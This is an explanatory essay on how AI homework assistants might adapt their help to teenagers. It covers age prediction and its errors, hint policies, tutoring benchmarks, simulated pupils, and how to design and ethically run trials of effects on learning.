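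A well-timed hint can still be useless if the assistant misdiagnoses the student's mistake. Simple mistakes may be easy to diagnose. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* describes a tester who deliberately wrote 0.000084 in scientific notation with an exponent of −7 instead of −5. ChatGPT identified the mistake and explained how to correct it. But one wrong answer can have several causes. If a student solves 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and gets x = −7, she may have made a careless sign error, or she may not understand why adding 12 to one side means adding it to the other. A reminder to be careful would help only with a careless error, so the assistant should ask to see her working.

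The assistant's explanation may also be wrong. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, point to one of OpenAI's own examples, an interactive diagram of the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Moving the sliders did not change the other quantities correctly.

A student frustrated by a stricter assistant can switch to another one. Laura Yeager, the school principal in Weldon's article, expects teenagers who want shortcuts to keep finding them. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them depend more on the system. They suggest that ordinary assistants give feedback by default, without blocking full answers. For example, after solving a student's fifth calculus problem of the week, the assistant could tell her which step she has been leaving to it and offer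 her a few problems on that step. Nobody has tested whether teenagers would accept the offer.

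## Which users should get which behaviour

An assistant that starts with a hint will help some people and annoy others, so its provider needs a rule for who gets one. OpenAI mainly uses age, since its homework reminders are part of ChatGPT for Teens. A provider could also go by the user's skill or the purpose of the task, or let the user, a parent or a teacher choose.

| Trigger | What the assistant must know | How it could know | Who gets the wrong behaviour |
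|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Whether the user is under 18 | A stated birth date, patterns of use, a face scan or a document | Adult beginners, skilled teenagers, and teenagers who say they are adults |
| Skill | What she can do unaided at this kind of task | Her first attempt, or a short diagnostic question | Students who paste in someone else's attempt, and able students with an unrelated weakness, such as spelling |
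| Purpose | Whether the task is meant to teach her | Asking her, or recognising a worksheet | Students who say their homework is for a job, and teachers who want an answer key |
| Choice | What she, a parent or a teacher has chosen | A setting | Students who need practice but don't choose it |

Purpose should decide whether the assistant teaches at all, and skill should decide how much help a learner gets. Age tells the assistant neither of these things directly. It is useful mainly as a clue to purpose, since a 14-year-old who pastes in an equation is probably doing homework and a 40-year-old may not be. (Age matters more for protections against sexual content or self-harm, which are a separate question.)

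A student can mislead an assistant that relies on the user's stated purpose by typing "this is for work". A setting chosen by the teacher is harder to get around, and the teacher usually has better information because they know what the assignment is for, but the setting applies only in the school's software.

Parents have less control than they may think. A teenager decides whether to link her ChatGPT account to a parent's and can unlink it at any time, according to Common Sense Media. Torney and Radesky add that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't use them.

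### Three hard cases

A 15-year-old boy who has been programming since he was nine might ask an assistant to write a function that sorts dates for an app he is building. A rule based on age would give him a hint, even though he could easily write the function himself. In announcing its teenage version, OpenAI praises three students in Virginia who used AI to speed up work on a system that finds earthquake survivors through Wi-Fi signals. Hints at every step would have slowed them down needlessly.

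But the boy is an expert only at some things. If he wants to learn a kind of programming he has never tried, he is a beginner again, like the experienced programmers who learned less about a new library when AI helped them. He may also be an ordinary 15-year-old at history. An assistant that wrote his history essay because he was "advanced" at programming would make a worse mistake than one that gave him a hint about dates he didn't need.

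The right behaviour is less clear for his computer science homework. If the class is learning to sort a list and he mastered that years ago, doing it again will teach him little. The assistant still shouldn't write it for him just because he is skilled, since the teacher may be grading it as his own work. The assistant could suggest that he ask for a harder assignment.

A 40-year-old woman relearning algebra to get into a nursing course has the opposite problem. Her age puts her in the adult version, which doesn't include the homework reminders, so she has to know about Study mode and turn it on. An equation she types in looks the same as one from a father checking his daughter's answers. The assistant could ask whether she wants to practise or just needs the solution, and she will probably answer truthfully because she has no teacher to deceive.

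The third case is a 14-year-old girl with dyslexia, which makes it hard to read and spell words accurately. She has a good argument about banning cars, but her draft is full of misspellings. An assistant that judged her by her spelling might treat her as a beginner at arguing and offer an outline she doesn't need. If it withheld all help because she was doing homework, spelling would use up her attention.

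For this essay, the assistant should correct her spelling, read her draft aloud if she wants, and leave the reasons and their order to her. If she is also taking spelling lessons, it should let her try the words from those lessons first. The assistant therefore needs to know what each part of the task is for, which she or her teacher can explain without disclosing a diagnosis. She might write, "Fix my spelling, but don't change my argument."

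Rules against outsourcing, such as the UK one about pasted text, could catch her by mistake if she dictated her essay in another program. A teenage mode may also be harder for her to read. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's replies became about half as long after the teenage version launched, but their reading level on the same set of mental-health questions rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth.

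### How providers establish age

The simplest way to find out a user's age is to ask for a birth date and accept the answer. This is free, but it fails whenever a 13-year-old says she is 19.

ChatGPT therefore also predicts age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system may consider the general topics a person discusses, the times of day she uses ChatGPT, and how long her account has existed. The prediction can change, so an adult may be moved to the teenage version after months in the ordinary one. She keeps her account, and can get the adult version back by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction.

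OpenAI says on its help page that its age predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were wrongly stuck in the teenage mode and considered having to prove their age an invasion of privacy.

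Common Sense Media's testers tried to trigger the system using accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched them to the teenage version, even when they said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged it. A test on a few accounts can't provide an error rate, and the system may need more than a week of activity. But Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reasonably argues that seven days is a long time for a child to go without the protections.

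There is little independent evidence on this kind of prediction. An Australian government-funded trial reviewed nine providers that infer age from facts or behaviour. For example, being enrolled in Year 9 suggests an age of 13 to 15. The trial's report, Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025), assessed accuracy "as claimed" from documents and interviews but did not measure it.

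There is better data on the accuracy of face scans. In the same trial, the best systems were wrong by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 years (Age Check Certification Scheme, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D*, 2025). Some were less accurate for people who weren't white, and for women and girls near an age limit. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested software on millions of official photographs for the US standards agency, NIST. For people aged 18 to 24, the better programs were wrong by about two to three years on average. Accuracy could also vary widely with the type of image. One program's average error was 2.8 years on police mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs.

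Shops deal with this kind of uncertainty by asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof that they are over 18. Software can do the same, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best program in NIST's May update wrongly judged only 1.7% of minors to be over 25. However, this approach also requires many people aged 18 to 24 to show a document.

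An age estimate with a margin of error of several years is useless for deciding how to teach a teenager, because that margin covers most of secondary school. The Australian trial found a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, according to Biometric Update, and systems consistently did worse at the 13-year limit. Identity documents are much more reliable because they give a date of birth, but many 13-year-olds don't have a suitable one.

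### What a wrong guess costs

Small error rates can still produce many wrong guesses when most users are adults. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of an assistant's users are under 18. A classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 users:

| | Flagged as under 18 | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
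| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

One flagged user in three is an adult (45 of 135), and the classifier misses one minor in ten. If half the users were under 18, as might happen with a homework app, the same classifier would flag 450 minors and 25 adults, so about one flagged user in 19 would be an adult. The 12% reported for OpenAI is close to the 10% miss rate in this example. But OpenAI has not published how many adults it flags, so outsiders can't work out how many people in its teenage version are adults.

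If the assistant responds to a flag by starting with a hint, the 45 adults lose a few seconds each time and can reply "just solve it". If it instead refuses to serve flagged users, those adults must send a company an image of their face or passport to keep using it, and those without a suitable document may have to stop. The ten missed minors get the ordinary assistant under either policy.

A needless hint does little harm, so the provider can also flag more people. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 98 of the 100 minors but also flags 180 of the 900 adults. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged users are now adults, which would be unacceptable if they lost access but is tolerable if they see one unwanted hint. A provider could also start with a hint whenever a request looks like homework, whatever the user's age, and would then need no age classifier for this purpose.

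Showing a hint to the wrong person does little harm because people can easily skip it, but the students who need it can skip it too. ChatGPT's homework reminders barely inconvenience an adult who sees one by mistake, but in Common Sense Media's tests they never stopped the assistant from completing an assignment. Requiring a real attempt first would probably teach more, but it would also annoy a wrongly flagged adult more. The stricter the behaviour, the more it matters that the assistant has correctly judged what the person is trying to do.

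Common Sense Media goes much further and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safer. Its case rests largely on how ChatGPT responds to young people in crisis, where a mistake can be fatal, and arguing that hints do little harm doesn't rebut that case. But under a ban, an adult mistaken for a teenager would be shut out instead of just getting hints, and a teenager who got past the ban would have an assistant designed for adults.

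### Rights, privacy and going elsewhere

One objection is that giving teenagers hints when they ask for answers is paternalistic. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, gives children the right to seek and receive information. It also says that parents should guide children in line with their "evolving capacities", meaning that parents should defer more to children's own judgement as they become able to exercise it. The convention binds governments rather than companies, but this principle is a good guide for companies too.

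In English law, for example, a child under 16 has been able to consent to medical treatment since a 1985 House of Lords ruling, provided she understands well enough what it involves. A doctor has to consider the particular child and treatment, not just the child's age.

An assistant should give a direct answer to a 14-year-old who asks about contraception or how to appeal against being expelled, because she needs the answer and nobody set the question as an exercise. When a teacher has set an exercise, the assistant can offer a hint without denying her information, provided that she can get a full explanation after trying. She should also have more say as she gets older. A teacher or parent might choose the default behaviour for a 13-year-old, while a 17-year-old chooses her own and can see why the assistant suggests something else. In Common Sense Media's tests, however, ChatGPT treated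 13- and 17-year-olds alike.

The privacy objection is strongest against age checks, but a rule based on skill may need even more personal information. The assistant can only know that a student keeps making mistakes with brackets if it records them. According to the Australian trial, continuous monitoring to infer age can turn into profiling, and a record of everything a child gets wrong could too. Common Sense Media found that memory and personalised marketing were on by default in the new teenage accounts it set up, although OpenAI says it doesn't show ads to users it identifies as under 18. An assistant can avoid most of these privacy problems by judging skill from the current attempt and not storing it, unless the student wants it to keep track. Asking about the student's purpose requires even less information.

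Unequal access to human help is a more difficult problem. Racquel Gibson, a mathematics teacher in Miami whom OpenAI quotes, points out that some students have nobody at home to ask when they get stuck. If the assistant keeps giving such a student hints that don't work, she can't finish the problem, while a classmate can ask her mother, who is an engineer. The assistant should therefore explain the method in full when hints fail. Denying teenagers access altogether would also hurt students without help at home the most. Relying on parents to turn on the learning features has a similar flaw, because the children whose parents do so probably already get more help.

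The strictest assistant may not produce the most practice, because some students may leave it for another one. Nobody has good figures on how many would. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 students abandon an assistant that insists on an attempt, and the other 40 all practise. If only ten abandon a milder assistant and half of the other 90 practise, 45 students practise. With different numbers, the strict assistant could produce more practice, so providers would have to measure what students do after they leave as well as while they stay.

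## How to test an assistant's effect on development

A provider can test in an afternoon whether its assistant will write a 13-year-old's essay, but it takes three years to find out whether the student writes worse at 16 because of the assistant. It makes sense to run the quick tests first, to avoid spending years on a trial of an assistant that is supposed to give hints but doesn't. But *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) warns against confusing whether a change to an assistant alters the help students get with whether the new help improves their learning.

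### Testing what the assistant does

A tester can start with a fixed script in which she poses as a 13-year-old. She sends the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 with the wrong answer x = 9, which comes from multiplying only the x by 3. Her other messages are two demands for the answer, a corrected attempt and a new equation. She runs the script many times, because the assistant's replies vary, and then again with the stated age changed to 40.

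| Behaviour | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| Giving away answers | Whether x = 17 appears before the pupil has tried again |
| Diagnosis | Whether the assistant identifies the brackets as the problem |
| Fading | Whether it gives less help with the second equation after she has solved the first |
| Holding firm | Whether it still asks for an attempt after she has twice demanded the answer |

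A script gives every assistant the same test but can't react to the replies as a real pupil would, so researchers often have another AI model play the pupil. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, did this with matched teenage and adult characters. They ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, on many subjects besides schoolwork, and used an AI judge to score the replies. Experts reviewed a sample, and most of them agreed with the judge in 83% of cases. Models score better for guiding a student towards her own solution and worse for completing the task without teaching her anything. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 69% of evaluations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53%. These averages cover so many subjects that they are a poor guide to how the models handle schoolwork.

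Scale Labs' *TutorBench* covers tutoring in more detail, with 1,490 examples from mathematics, science and computing. Expert tutors wrote a checklist for each example, and a model loses five points for a serious failure such as giving the answer to a student who wanted a hint. Muse Spark leads with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 55.7%. The scores are low partly because Scale Labs kept only examples on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%, so GPT-5.4 Pro probably does better with ordinary questions.

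A benchmark that always rewards withholding help would favour an assistant that leaves beginners stuck. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues tested whether AI tutors matched their help to what the pupil needed at that point. Experienced teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions with pupils in grades 2 to 7 (roughly ages 7 to 13) and marked points where the pupil needed support or was ready for a harder challenge. An AI tutor then took over at 520 of these points, with another model playing the pupil. The table shows how often three of the seven tutors responded in the right way when given a general instruction to tutor well, and when given one that explained when to support and when to challenge.

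| Tutor | Gave suitable support when needed | Challenged a pupil who was ready | Avoided helping too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62%, then 86% | 21%, then 83% | 46%, then 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73%, then 90% | 22%, then 71% | 55%, then 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27%, then 77% | 5%, then 53% | 17%, then 67% |
| Human tutors in the original sessions | 46% | 18% | 50% |

The models could evidently teach much better than they did by default. The human scores are a poor guide to human tutoring in general, because the teachers were looking for moments the tutors had handled badly as well as ones they had handled well. The scores for how replies challenged pupils are also rough, because Claude Opus 4.8 judged all the replies, including its own, and missed nearly half of the challenges the teachers noticed when its judgments were checked against their notes.

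These tests last a few minutes, which is too short to show whether an assistant reduces its help over a month. Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models for Teaching* describes EduClaw-Bench, which simulates 30 days of lessons. Almost none of the AI systems tested tutored well for the whole period. To do that, an assistant has to remember what the pupil could do the week before.

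### How well simulated pupils match real ones

Simulated pupils are much easier to teach than real ones. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI models predict each pupil reply in online conversations between middle-school pupils and human tutors. When the real pupil made a mistake, models told only to act like a student reproduced it just 1 to 3% of the time. Models trained on real conversations did so 5 to 8% of the time. This is a demanding test, since a pupil might make a different mistake on another day. But the models without this training also gave too many right answers, and one version wrote 11 words per reply when real pupils wrote four.

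When simulated pupils do make mistakes, these can be superficial slips instead of stable misconceptions, as *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A girl who believes that the number outside the brackets multiplies only the x will expand 5(x − 2) as 5x − 2, and will make the same mistake in the next problem. A simulated pupil may get the next problem right whatever the tutor says, which makes a useless explanation look like a good one.

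Training a separate simulator for each pupil helps a little. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 60 real learners of chess, English or mathematics. In mathematics, the simulators picked the same multiple-choice answer as their pupil 64% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 playing the same pupils. After a wrong answer and an explanation from a tutor, the simulators switched to the right answer 92% of the time. Yang and colleagues count this as a success, but it may be a fault, because an AI model wrote the mathematics explanations for the study and nobody knows how many of the real pupils would have understood them. The simulators also don't model how pupils learn and forget over time.

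Telling a model to play a pupil of a certain age mostly changes how it talks. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of child safety, had a model play a child aged 7 to 11 who writes short, simple messages. Those instructions may be enough for testing safety, but they don't determine what the simulated child knows about a subject such as fractions. A simulated 13-year-old can therefore show whether an assistant responds to a stated age, but not whether a real 13-year-old would learn from the response.

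*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) criticises benchmarks for assuming that the student and the chatbot are both trying to get the student past a difficulty. A real student with an essay due tomorrow may only want to finish it.

### Testing whether people learn

Few researchers who study AI tutors measure learning. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutors and the methods behind them. Researchers assessed the quality of the teaching in 77 of the studies, measured what people learned in ten, and tested transfer or delayed retention in only one. Many of the studies that didn't measure learning had other aims, such as building a better simulated pupil, so the omission isn't always a failure. But a company that trains its assistant to score well on teaching quality could raise the score without improving anyone's learning.

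Researchers could randomly assign students to practise for several weeks with no assistant, an ordinary assistant or one that asks students for an attempt before helping. All the students would then take a supervised test without AI, and another at least a month later. Yan and colleagues recommend testing both retention and transfer. If the students had practised essays on city policy, the later test could include another such essay to test retention and a letter disputing a claim about history to test transfer.

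The analysis should compare everyone offered the assistant with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it (an intention-to-treat analysis). OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of Study mode with more than 300 college students, some of whom used it much less than others. If the light users had been dropped, the remaining students would have been keener than the comparison group. Students offered Study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, with no clear difference in neuroscience. The comparison group studied with ordinary websites and no AI, so the trial can't show whether Study mode is better than plain ChatGPT.

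For a 14-year-old, the tests could look like this:

| Ability | Task without AI | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A timed essay on a new topic | The claim, the reasons and the answer to an objection, separately from spelling |
| Reasoning | Short arguments on unfamiliar subjects, some with a hidden flaw | Whether she finds the flaw and can explain it |
| Judging her own knowledge | A confidence rating from 0 to 100% after each answer | Calibration bias, the Brier score and meta-d′ |

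The essay markers shouldn't know which students practised with AI. To test whether students know when to get help, researchers could add a separate task in which a right answer earns 10 points without the assistant and 6 with it. They could then compare each student's choices with the ones that would have earned the most points, as Gilbert and colleagues did with reminders.

Calibration bias shows whether someone is overconfident or underconfident overall:

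calibration bias = mean confidence − mean accuracy

The Brier score also takes account of whether she was confident about the right answers:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is her confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose three students each get five out of ten questions right:

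| Student | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration bias | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Cara | 90% | 90% | +0.40 | 0.41 |

Ana and Ben both have a bias of zero, but only Ben knows which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this difference, but it also depends on skill. A student who gets nine out of ten right and says 90% every time scores 0.09, much better than Ana, although she can't tell her right answers from her wrong one either. If an assistant left students worse at algebra, their Brier scores could get worse even if they judged their own answers as accurately as before.

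Meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime") is meant to separate self-judgement from skill. Suppose a student decides whether each of 200 short arguments is valid and rates her confidence each time. Researchers calculate d′, which measures how well she tells valid arguments from invalid ones, with 0 meaning she is guessing. They also measure how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce this separation in someone whose confidence made full use of the information behind her answers. If the student's d′ is 1.5 and her meta-d′ is 1.2, the ratio is 0.8, so some of that information is missing from her confidence ratings. This ratio allows a fairer comparison between people of different skill than a Brier score does. But estimating it requires many two-choice questions, so it can't be used to measure how well she judges her own essays.

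### Comparing adolescents with adults

To find out whether the same use of an assistant affects adolescents more than adults, researchers need four groups: adolescents and adults, each with and without AI. Suppose adolescents average 60 marks after practising without AI and 52 after practising with it, while adults average 62 and 58. Practising with AI lowered the average by eight marks for adolescents and four for adults, so the effect on adolescents was four marks larger.

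The adolescents and adults should start at the same skill level. One way to ensure this is to teach a method that almost nobody knows, such as a particular way of drawing an argument as a diagram. For writing, researchers would have to match people by test score, which is harder. A 40-year-old who scores like a typical 14-year-old may be a weak writer or may have had a bad day. Testing people twice, on different days, would make the match more reliable.

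Both age groups should also get the same help. If people can ask for as many answers as they like, the adolescents may ask for more, and the trial couldn't separate how much they use AI from how strongly it affects them. The assistant could instead give everyone the answer to every second practice problem. A separate trial in which people choose how much help to get would show who outsources more. Lin and Al-Hada want researchers to specify in advance how developmental stage, prior knowledge and accurate self-monitoring should change the results. This would stop them from trying dozens of subgroups until one showed a difference.

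Such a trial would have to be very large. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two equal groups, the total number of people needed is

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.2, about the size of the loss in the Turkish experiment, needs 784 people. For a difference between two age groups' effects, the 4 becomes 16. The trial now has two uncertain effects instead of one, and it has to estimate each from half of the participants.

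| What researchers want to detect | People, if assigned individually | People, if assigned in classes of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| An effect of 0.2 in one age group | 784 | 2,666 |
| A difference of 0.2 between two age groups' effects | 3,136 | 10,663 |
| A difference of 0.1 between two age groups' effects | 12,544 | 42,650 |

The numbers in the right-hand column are larger because pupils in the same class share a teacher, so 25 classmates provide less information than 25 strangers. If a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the numbers are multiplied by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. Adults who signed up individually wouldn't need this adjustment, so the numbers for a mixed trial would fall between the two columns.

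The bottom row is probably the most realistic. If adults lose 0.2, a difference of 0.2 would mean that adolescents lose twice as much. If adolescents lose 0.3, the difference is only 0.1, which would still matter, but the trial would need more than 12,000 people to detect it. A test before the trial that correlates at 0.7 with the final test cuts the number needed by about half. But if 30% of the people assigned to work without AI use it anyway, the measured difference shrinks by 30% and the number needed doubles.

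A small trial that found no difference between adolescents' and adults' losses would show very little. With 400 people, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.39 of a standard deviation either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with adolescents losing much more than adults, or much less.

### Following students for years

The same trial could test recovery. After the practice period, nobody would use AI for 20 weeks, and everyone would get the same teaching, with a test every few weeks. Suppose the adolescents who had used AI started this phase 0.4 standard deviations behind those who had not and finished it 0.1 behind, while the same gap among adults fell only from 0.2 to 0.15. The assistant would then have affected adolescents more, but they would also have recovered better. A single test at the end of the practice period would have shown the larger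 gap among adolescents but missed their recovery.

Researchers studying years of ordinary use have to rely more on what students choose to do. A cohort study could follow several thousand children from age 11 to 20, testing them without AI every year and collecting logs of their use with permission. The logs would show whether a student asked for a whole essay or for criticism of her own, which a survey can't do reliably. But they would miss anything she did with another company's assistant. Lin and Al-Hada suggest also asking students brief questions at random moments about what they are doing. Even perfect records wouldn't eliminate self-selection, because students who are falling behind may turn to AI for that reason.

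Schools that introduce an assistant at different times offer a better comparison. OpenAI says that countries adopting its education products typically do so in phases. A ministry could draw lots to decide which 60 schools start this September and which 60 start a year later. Both groups would live through the same exam reforms and news about AI, so for that year the difference between them would be a fair estimate of the effect of the school's assistant. Once the second group started, the comparison would only be between longer and shorter use. Many pupils in both groups would also have a chatbot at home, so the roll-out couldn't measure the overall effect of AI on them.

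The largest study of this kind under way is in Estonia, where ChatGPT Edu reaches more than 20,000 students, according to OpenAI. OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford are testing a set of measures on nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Software labels the students' anonymised chats for qualities such as persistence and planning, and the students take standard tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after the study. The results could show whether the chat labels predict what students can do alone. But the students are too old to reveal much about 13-year-olds, and several months is a short time for learning to write. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had not yet published any long-term results.

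### Monitoring children's thinking like their height

In her Brookings article on "cognitive stunting", Winthrop proposes that Congress look into how to track children's thinking as doctors track their height. She suggests building on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Toolbox and the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study. The Toolbox includes short cognitive tests with norms for each age from 7 to over 85, and a companion version covers ages 3 to 6. The ABCD study follows more than 10,000 young people. Winthrop asks, but does not answer, whether these tools would detect the effects of less effortful thinking.

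The NIH Toolbox would probably miss much of an assistant's effect on development, because it mainly tests basic abilities such as attention, working memory, processing speed and vocabulary. A student who has had an assistant write her essays for three years could do well on all of these and still be unable to answer an objection. A normal score might therefore reassure her parents when it shouldn't. Monitoring would need to include a short piece of unaided writing, some flawed arguments to evaluate and a measure of how well her confidence matches her accuracy.

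It would also work better for groups than for individual children. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, a loss of 0.2 standard deviations is three points, and one child's score can easily change by that much between two sittings. An average over 10,000 children would show the loss clearly, provided that the testers didn't recalculate what was normal for each age in the meantime, which would hide a decline shared by all children.

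The ABCD study enrolled children aged 9 or 10 between 2016 and 2018, so it has several years of results from before they could use an AI assistant. But they were already about 13 to 16 when ChatGPT came out, and had recently been through the pandemic school closures. A change in their scores after 2022 could have several causes, and Winthrop herself mentions social media, sleep and exercise. To study children who have had assistants since primary school, researchers would have to recruit a younger group.

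### Ethics, consent and assistants that change

No ethics committee should let researchers assign 13-year-olds to have an AI assistant write their essays for three years, but researchers can learn a lot from other experiments. They could compare an ordinary assistant with one that asks students to try first, or randomly assign some students who already use AI heavily to write in class without it for a term. A short trial in which the assistant supplies answers is easier to justify if everyone gets extra teaching afterwards, which would also let researchers test whether students who fell behind can catch up. An independent committee could check results each term and stop the trial if one group fell too far behind.

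Both the child and her parents should agree to her taking part. She may find it hard to refuse her own teacher, so somebody else should ask, and her answer must not affect her marks. Chat logs need particular care, because a student may ask the assistant about an equation and then about a panic attack. Researchers can often store a label such as "asked for the full answer" and delete the message. They also need to decide beforehand what to do if a message suggests that a child is in danger.

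During a two-year trial, the company will probably replace the model that the assistant runs on. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the result averages the effects of two different assistants. Researchers can ask the company to keep the old version running. They would then get a clear result, but about an assistant that hardly anyone may be using by the time it is published. If they let the model change, they measure the effect of having access to whatever version is current, which is closer to what a school needs to know.

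In either case, they should record the assistant's version and instructions, and run the same scripted conversations every week to see whether its behaviour has changed. SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* reports that OpenAI wants its network of researchers to continue across future models. The results of an earlier trial are more likely to apply to a new model if it gives the same kind of help as the old one in the scripted tests, but they may not apply if the new model is so much better at writing essays that students ask it for more of them.
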